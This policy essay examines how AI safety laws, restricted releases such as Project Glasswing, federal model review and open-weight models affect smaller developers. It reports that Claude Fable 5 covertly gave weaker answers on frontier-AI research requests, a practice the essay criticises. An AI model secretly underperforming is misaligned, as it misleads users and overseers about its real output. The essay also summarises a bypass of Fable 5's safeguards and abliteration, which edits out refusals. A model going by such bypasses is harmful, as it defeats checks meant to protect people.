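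Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the argument, saying that company officers would have had to swear to uncertain estimates of risk and that start-ups would have needed expensive outside lawyers, while large companies already had their own. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty. They also limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, although the state's attorney general could still have asked a court to stop a violation earlier.

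After those changes, the main risk left for a covered start-up was owing a large sum after an accident. The fines depended on the cost of the model rather than the company's revenue, so they could have been very large for a company that had spent heavily on training but sold little. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

### The risk of losing free models

Critics had a better argument, which was that the bill could hurt start-ups it did not cover. Many start-ups build on open-weight models because they are cheap. If the bill had discouraged Meta from releasing Llama, those start-ups would have had to pay for a closed model or use a weaker one. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* calls this the critics' "ultimate fear". It also quotes the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who thought the bill could concentrate AI in a few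 big companies.

Meta encouraged the fear by complaining, in a letter to Wiener, of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Mozilla and its partners compared an open-weight model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

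The final text supports part of this complaint. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes from modified copies of their models as well as from the originals, and to consider that others might remove the safeguards. Because Meta cannot control downloaded copies of Llama, it would have had to decide before release whether a version without safeguards posed an unreasonable risk.

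The bill made some allowance for open-weight models. Its shutdown requirement would have covered only the copies a developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to recall downloaded ones. Developers would not have been responsible for harm to which their model did not materially contribute, or for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which was below the threshold. Start-ups could have kept using it, so the risk to them was that Meta might withhold a later, larger model.

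Nobody can know whether Meta would have done so. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open-source models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Chinese companies took the lead in open-weight models anyway, though they might have done so sooner if it had become law.

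### Where the labs stood

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047. It argued that the federal government had the expertise to deal with weapons and other national security threats, and that state laws would produce a fragmented system. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta also opposed the bill, mainly because of its effect on open-weight models.

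Anthropic (2024) gave the bill cautious support after asking for changes. It told Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but that it was not certain. It considered the burden feasible "for companies like ours" and expected the bill to largely exempt smaller companies. It still disliked several provisions, including short deadlines for reporting incidents and the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred. It had also argued successfully for dropping the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that would have issued safety guidance.

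Some investors called the bill a plan by market leaders to shut out competitors, but the labs' positions fit this theory poorly. Transformer noted that no large technology company had publicly supported the bill, and many had opposed it. Anthropic's support fits the theory better, since the bill required safety policies like the one Anthropic already had. But Anthropic had also asked for weaker enforcement, which would have reduced the burden on its competitors too.

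One clause could have helped the leading labs, whatever their intentions. When deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered whether its safety policy was worse than those of companies with similarly powerful models. Courts could therefore have compared a start-up that had just reached the frontier with labs that had hundreds of safety staff. The clause would have given legal force to the "race to the top", because each improvement by a leading lab could have raised the standard for everyone else at the frontier.

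### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California should act before a catastrophe happened. But he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

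Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated models by size rather than danger. A law based on danger would have to cover some small developers that SB 1047 exempted, and many of those who had asked for the veto would have found it much harder to comply with. Newsom also mentioned the risk of holding back innovation, but he did not say that the bill would burden start-ups too much.

### How SB 53 answered the objections

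Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), keeps the compute threshold he had criticised and adds a revenue threshold for most duties. The California State Assembly first set the revenue threshold at $100 million a year to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A company must include the revenue of any company it controls or that controls it, so a large company cannot avoid these duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

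SB 53 also replaced most of the earlier bill's liability with disclosure. Companies above both thresholds must publish a safety framework and summarise their tests for catastrophic risk when they release a model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not require them to hire an auditor or be able to shut a model down, and it does not forbid them to release a dangerous model.

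A large developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, which gives it a reason to keep its promises but also to make fewer or vaguer ones. The law limits that temptation by listing ten subjects that every framework must address, including outside testing and protection against theft, but each company decides how strict its measures will be. As with Europe's code, the leading labs could comply largely by continuing what they already did.

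Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would turn voluntary promises into "a level playing field". A careful lab loses less business to a careless one if both must test their models and publish the results. The law evens competition mainly among large companies, because those below the revenue threshold do not have to publish frameworks.

Companies that pass the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold have only limited duties. They must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents. They must also protect whistleblowers and be truthful about catastrophic risks. The law's fines of up to $1 million apply only to large developers, although an employee of a smaller one could still sue over retaliation.

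Downstream developers are better protected under SB 53 than under SB 1047. Although SB 53 counts both the original training and any later training when it measures a model, a company becomes a "frontier developer" only if it has used, or plans to use, enough computing power itself. A start-up that spends $1 million adapting a frontier model therefore has no duties under the law, even if the original maker spent $1 billion.

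Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta gave it qualified support. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored the bill, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature (2025). Their sponsorship makes it harder to argue that a lab designed the law for itself, though a White House adviser accused Anthropic of regulatory capture soon after the bill passed.

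### The public computing cluster

Both Californian measures included a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The cluster could help them with the cost of computing power, an obstacle that an exemption from safety duties does not remove. Mozilla and its partners praised the idea, although they wanted major changes to SB 1047.

SB 1047 would only have set up a group to design the CalCompute cluster, and only if lawmakers provided money. Opponents complained in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that the bill had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study that might never lead to anything. After the veto, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* nevertheless said the bill had "established CalCompute".

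SB 53 also provided no funding, so although it exempts smaller developers, it does not by itself give them computing power. Its section on CalCompute, a planned computing cluster, takes effect only if lawmakers approve money in a budget or another measure. A group of 14 experts would then estimate the cost, suggest sources of money and recommend who should get access. Its report is due by 1 January 2027, after which the group dissolves. Building and running the cluster would require a further decision and far more money.

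### Three invented developers

The following companies show how the thresholds apply together. The cost estimates assume H100 chips that each cost $2 an hour and perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

| | Medical software firm | Well-funded start-up | Frontier lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 million | $50 million | $10 billion |
| AI training | Spends $200,000 adapting an open-weight model | Trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, costing about $280 million | Trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, costing about $1.4 billion |
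| Duties under SB 1047 | None | All | All |
| Largest first fine under SB 1047 | None | $28 million | $140 million |
| Duties under SB 53 | None | Short model reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | All |
| Largest fine under SB 53 | None | None | $1 million per violation |
| Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | No | No | Yes |

The medical software firm is far below the thresholds in every law, so it would have no duties of its own, though it could lose access to a model if its supplier withdrew it. Most of the companies the investors spoke for in 2024 were probably more like this firm than like the other two.

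SB 53 made the greatest difference to companies like the start-up. SB 1047 would have applied the same rules to the start-up and the frontier lab, and the maximum fine for a first violation would have equalled 56% of the start-up's yearly revenue and 1.4% of the lab's. A second violation could have cost the start-up about $83 million, more than its yearly revenue. Under SB 53, the start-up can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model without having to publish a safety framework, as long as it sells little and no large company controls it.

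The lab has to comply with every requirement, but the fines are small for a company of its size. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of its revenue. Bad publicity, or a lawsuit that used its published documents as evidence, might be a stronger deterrent.

On the same assumptions, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. If the price of computing fell by a third, a model of that size would cost less than SB 1047's $100 million threshold, and the bill would no longer have covered it. SB 53 has no cost threshold, so more start-ups will become frontier developers as computing gets cheaper. Most of them will have only the shorter list of duties until their revenue passes $500 million.

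### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies rather than models goes further than SB 53. They argue that much of the danger comes from how a lab operates as a whole. A lab may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and thieves may steal its research methods as well as its finished models. A regulator that looks at one training run at a time could miss both problems. The proposal resembles bank supervision, in which governments examine the whole institution rather than approve each loan.

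A company threshold is also easier to plan for and to check. A firm usually knows at the start of a year whether it is among the largest spenders, whereas outsiders may never learn how many operations a developer used to train a model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider both points in its annual review of the law's definitions.

SB 53 adopted part of this approach. Its most extensive duties depend on a company's revenue, and its rules on internal use cover risks that exist before a model goes on sale. But none of its duties apply until a company trains a sufficiently large model. A firm that spent billions on many smaller models would stay outside the law, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover it if its total spending were high enough.

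Whether a threshold is based on spending or revenue matters a great deal to challengers. The invented start-up spent $280 million on one model but earned only $50 million. A spending threshold could impose the full duties on it before it had the income to pay for them. A revenue threshold spares it until it can afford them, but leaves a company with frontier abilities and few customers under light supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold therefore fits the safety purpose better, while California's revenue threshold is easier on new competitors.

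Either threshold creates difficulties for a growing firm. SB 53's threshold is based on revenue in the previous calendar year, so if the start-up earned $600 million in 2026, it would have to meet all the Californian duties from January 2027. Under the Illinois timetable, it would also need to prepare for audits the following year. A firm that size should be able to afford a framework, but it might struggle to hire people who can write and apply one.

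Cheap but capable models are a greater problem for safety. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at less than $6 million. V3 competed with the best American models, yet its training compute was far below every threshold in the table. A small developer that trained a similarly powerful and dangerous model with as little compute would have no duties under any of these laws. The opening section of SB 53 says that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation.

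Such legislation could remove the protection small developers have now. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, but lawmakers could lower the revenue threshold to the $100 million that the Assembly first considered. So far they have raised it, and the later states have copied the higher figure. But developers' duties have grown. California dropped SB 1047's yearly audits, and Illinois brought them back less than two years after the veto. A developer that is exempt today cannot be sure it will stay exempt as it grows.

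The Illinois audits could also strengthen cautious customers' preference for large labs. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that most of the state's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller developer could pay for its own audit to reassure customers, but would then lose much of the benefit of its exemption.

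### Evidence since the first law took effect

Only California's law has taken effect. Readers can use documents such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework to compare companies' promises but not their compliance costs.

In January 2027, California will begin publishing official summaries of serious incidents and whistleblower reports. The summaries will be anonymous and combine information from several companies, so they may not show whether small or large developers had more problems. SB 53 does not require companies to report their compliance costs. Few companies have revenue near the law's threshold, so even a careful comparison of firms just above and below it might prove little.

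The 2024 predictions that companies would leave California are also hard to test, because they concerned a bill that never became law. Wiener pointed out that technology companies had given similar warnings about the state's 2018 privacy law and had stayed. Leaving would do little to free a company from the new laws if it still wanted customers in three of the largest American states. Congress could also override all three laws before researchers have enough data to judge them.

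## Restricted release of Claude Mythos and federal review of new models

The state laws let a lab decide when to release a model and to whom. In April 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. By the end of June the federal government had forced two newer Anthropic models off the market for 18 days and asked OpenAI to hold back new models.

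### Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic argued in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that other AI developers would soon have similar models and might not release them safely, so defenders needed to repair their software first.

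Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic chose the members, although maintainers of open-source software could apply.

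Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it paid only to run the model.

The Trump administration blocked an expansion of the programme on 30 April, according to the law firm Jones Walker. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion suits the programme's safety purpose, but few start-ups have that many people depending on their code.

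A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Its classifiers pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Glasswing members received Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access. Security teams can apply for any of them, and all three include Mythos 5.1. The general public's access is less certain, because Anthropic announced in November that it would pause general releases of new frontier models.

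### OpenAI's trusted-access scheme

OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 for general sale in April, with safeguards that it relaxed for people whose identity and purpose it had checked. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a program that exploits a published flaw. The ordinary version refuses, while the version for verified defenders writes the program so that they can test their own repairs. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI first gave to defenders of critical infrastructure, will also try the exploit on a live system that the user has permission to test.

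| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First restricted model | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, May 2026 |
| What outsiders lacked | A more capable model | Looser safeguards on much the same model |
| Who got access at first | Organisations Anthropic selected | Vetted applicants, with the Cyber version reserved for a smaller group |
| Current scheme | Three levels, all open to applications from security professionals | Daybreak Blue for individuals and organisations, Daybreak Red for approved organisations |

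A small security firm could get into OpenAI's scheme more easily, because it did not have to be important to the whole internet to apply. But OpenAI still decides case by case, and buying its products does not guarantee approval. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Approved users are not allowed to build this access into products for their own customers, which limits its value to a start-up that sells automated security tests. OpenAI runs a separate partner programme for such products.

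### Did the model's abilities justify the restriction?

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It treated finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) as separate skills, both of which an attacker needs.

The evidence on exploits was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, though with wide margins of error (3 to 13 months and 1 to 5 months, respectively). The UK's AI Security Institute also found Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models", with significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

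Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was better than older models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. But other users reported few false alarms, which saves experts a great deal of checking.

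Epoch AI concluded that Claude Mythos's abilities were not just hype, and that defenders would probably have to fix flaws much faster if it were widely available. This supports a temporary restriction, because the model improved most clearly at turning known flaws into attacks. It also suggests that defenders outside the programme lost less than Anthropic's announcement implied, since they could already find many flaws with commercially available models.

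### Security firms without access

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so Glasswing gave them a head start over competitors without access. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (simulated attacks to find weaknesses) in less than three weeks. A small firm that sells penetration tests would struggle to match that speed with older tools.

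Several facts limit this advantage. XBOW, a less famous security company, also got to test Mythos Preview, and many firms could apply to OpenAI instead. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests in which GPT-5.5-Cyber seemed just as good at finding flaws and writing exploits. But Epoch AI later found that some claims of equality between the two companies' models came from tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, or from benchmarks too easy to show a difference.

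A firm that Anthropic did not select may have waited up to six months, until the October programme, for an open application process for a Mythos model. There appear to be no published figures on customers or contracts such firms lost. Researchers could compare the sales of security firms that joined Glasswing with those of similar firms that joined later.

### Maintainers of free software

Volunteers maintain much of the free software that companies depend on. Glasswing searched their code for flaws at no charge, but also added to their work. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated as high or critical.

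Security experts had checked 1,752 of those serious reports and confirmed that 90.6% described real flaws, though only 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated. By then Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

Companies can fix their own code faster than open-source projects can. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product repaired more than 2,100 flaws using a generally available model less capable than Claude Mythos. Anthropic attributed much of the difference in speed to the fact that open-source repairs usually require volunteers and careful private reports. Commercial software could therefore become safer sooner than open-source competitors, even if both receive the same warnings.

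The $4 million in donations, split equally among the projects Anthropic searched, would come to less than $4,000 each. That could pay for a few days of expert help, but not a permanent security team. Still, the flaws existed before Anthropic looked for them, and maintainers are better off learning of them privately than from an attacker. OpenAI also offers selected maintainers credits and conditional access to its security tools.

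### Rival model developers

Anthropic gave Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia access to Mythos Preview, although all four develop their own models. This is hard to reconcile with a simple plan to keep the model from competitors. Anthropic also had a safety reason to include them, because much of the internet relies on their software or cloud services. Smaller model developers can rarely claim early access on those grounds.

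Anthropic restricted its competitors more directly when it released Fable 5. According to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Users would not know when this happened.

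Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Those affected would mainly be people building advanced models. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its own best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy made it more plausible that labs used safety as an excuse for monopoly.

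Anthropic apologised the day after the release and promised to make the limit visible, but did not promise to remove it. Its policy lists automated AI research as a danger, so it had a safety reason for slowing such work. The limit also protects Anthropic's lead, and fits the model of raising rivals' costs better than Glasswing does. Smaller developers now at least know when to use another model, although that model may be less capable.

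### The executive order of 2 June

Mythos also changed federal policy. In May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. Trump postponed the signing after speaking with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) remarked in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that even an order so deferential to the industry could not survive "a few last-minute calls".

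Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials had wanted 14. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the final version settled on 30. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told federal agencies to design a voluntary process with three steps:

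1. A developer asks whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose together which trusted partners get early access.

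The 30 days come before release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. But the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. Bills that would make testing compulsory are a separate matter for Congress.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that developers who do not participate could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. They also advised developers to have staff with security clearances ready for the classified tests. A frontier lab that already works with intelligence agencies has such staff, but a start-up may have to find them.

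The order could benefit some smaller organisations, though as users rather than developers. It told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The voluntary process was not ready when the government acted against Anthropic. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

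The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and shown how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that this was routine security work. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic's tests were right, the order did little to limit what attackers could do.

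On 26 June, the government sent a letter allowing some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that there were around 100 of them and that the original order had affected the NSA. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

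The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's own list includes early government access to important new models, staff to help official testers, and a large amount of computing power for government research. A small developer would find it much harder to offer the same.

The next model to be restricted was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release it openly on 26 June but, at the government's request, limited it to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later, on 8 July. OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

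These events are evidence against the view that federal review simply serves the leading labs. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its best public model, and OpenAI lost 12 days of general access to a new one. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, so the administration was unlikely to favour it. However, both labs could keep selling older models, which limited their losses.

### A framework that the public cannot read

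The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. That gave the three labs a chance to shape the rules before other developers knew what they were. The article does not show which comments the government accepted.

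On 4 August the White House presented the finished version to a wider group. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) named Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among those present, along with "a variety of smaller companies". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies had to rely largely on memory. Smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy, Nolan reported that week in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

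Citing people who attended the briefings, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, so open-weight developers, many of which are small, avoid the review and its delay.

On 9 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump to ask for the framework's publication (ARI, 2026). They argued that secrecy puts "smaller and open-source labs" at a disadvantage, and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts.

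The groups, which disagree about much else, include the consumer organisation Public Citizen, the conservative Americans for Prosperity, and the R Street Institute, which had opposed SB 1047. Their objection about open-source developers is weaker than the one about small closed developers, because the framework doesn't cover open models. They also wrote as if only the largest companies had seen the framework, although some smaller ones were at the August meeting. Their warning about market structure is a forecast, and there is little evidence so far to test it.

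### Is this a licensing system?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now decides what standards powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. It called the review framework "voluntary" in name only.

Officials showed that they can stop a release when they took two models off the market within hours, without a new law or a court hearing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks after the action against Anthropic, which had given it good reason to take a government request seriously.

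The evidence that developers need permission in advance is weaker. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without a formal licence, and the government intervened only afterwards. OpenAI agreed to a request, not an order, although refusing looked risky. Both cases came before the framework was finished, and neither involved an open model.

Anthropic lost access to its own market even though government testers had helped to check Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so cooperating does not protect a developer. The think tank described the export controls as an implicit threat to labs that do not cooperate, but the episode does not show that the government punishes such labs, because Anthropic had cooperated.

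"De facto licensing" fairly describes how the two labs restored access to their models or released them for general use in June and July. Whether it describes a lasting system depends on how the government responds when a developer releases a capable closed model without review. The framework is voluntary in practice if the government does nothing, but if it imposes export controls each time, calling the framework voluntary makes very little difference.

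In some ways an informal system is harder on developers than formal licensing, because licensing laws usually set out criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Anthropic, which supports a government power to block unsafe releases, asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear". The Center for American Progress has sharply different interests but wants similar limits on officials. It supports a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with disclosure and access to the courts.

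### A developer with no Washington office

A start-up whose first closed model might be good at hacking cannot look up whether the framework covers the model, because the framework is secret and the NSA's tests are classified. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to take part. They would have to decide without knowing exactly what they were joining.

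If the start-up asks for a review, it must keep paying for staff and computing power while it waits, with no income from the new model. A hypothetical company that spends $10 million a month on these would spend about that much during a 30-day review.

If the start-up skips the review, it risks an order like the one Anthropic received. It would then have to find the right officials, dispute the technical evidence and perhaps train a new classifier while its only product was unavailable. Anthropic dealt with at least four parts of the government and needed 18 days. A company with no policy staff could take longer and might run out of money first.

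The start-up could also avoid the framework by publishing the model's weights. That would help other developers, but the start-up would permanently give up control of a model that might be dangerous. A rule that covers only closed models gives small developers a reason to publish their weights.

The government could remove much of this uncertainty, without revealing its test questions, by publishing the definition of a covered model, a contact for developers, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. A ten-person company would still have less influence than Google, but it could find out whether its model needed a review before setting a release date.

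## Open-weight models and the dispute over distillation

The secret federal framework excludes open-weight models, and Europe's AI Act exempts many of them from some of its paperwork. Other safety rules are hard to apply to open-weight models because they are designed for developers that still control their models after release. Critics of SB 1047 feared such rules would deprive start-ups of the free models they build on. American labs accuse the Chinese makers of several leading open-weight models of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

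### Why safety rules fit open models badly

When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, could not do the same with Kimi K3, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them. Moonshot also cannot fix a flaw in those copies or ban a user who is planning an attack.

Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards by running it without classifiers and undoing its training to refuse dangerous requests. One method, called abliteration, finds the internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, reported an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on models altered this way.

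Closed labs can also watch for misuse. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, removed that risk.

Monitoring does not always stop an attack in time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected Russian spies who used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic could still cut off the group's access and learn how it worked. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no developer could have done either.

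### Why small developers depend on open weights

A start-up with an open-weight model can adapt it without paying for a training run, keep its customers' data on its own machines, and keep using the model if the supplier raises prices or closes. Some products also need a model that works offline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants where there is no signal. It also found that in September the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a common index, at 60% of the price.

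The largest open models are free to download but expensive to run. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). Just holding them in memory would take roughly 20 H100 chips, which would cost about $350,000 a year at $2 an hour each. Most small firms would therefore pay a hosting company to run the model. They still benefit from the open weights, because several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price.

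Open weights can also come with conditions. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, K2, required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. That requirement hardly affects a start-up, but *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the K3 licence as restrictive. Most developers also withhold the training data and code, so a small company can modify a released model but cannot rebuild it or produce the next version, and still depends on a large developer's willingness to keep publishing.

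### How far open models trail closed ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each leading open model's lag by finding the first public closed model to reach its score on an index of general ability. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

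Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), using an index of hacking benchmarks from Epoch AI, which also tracks general ability. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a slightly smaller gap in its own tests, and a larger one for models released in 2025.

| Ability measured | Gap between open and closed models |
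|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, models from January to September 2025 (UK AISI) | 6 to 10 months |

These figures may understate the gap, because labs have stronger unreleased models and developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on tests with public ones.

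It matters little to a start-up that an open model is three or four months behind closed ones if it can already do the job. The lag also limits what a restricted release can do for security. If open models stay about half a year behind in hacking, withholding a closed model gives defenders roughly that long to fix their software before anyone can download a similar model.

### Have the labs asked for a ban?

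Kimi K3 alarmed American companies when it launched in July 2026, because it performed nearly as well as their best models. Reports followed that officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 companies and organisations then signed an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and many start-ups.

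The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but wrote that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights". They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in an open model that its maker missed. They also warned against "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition.

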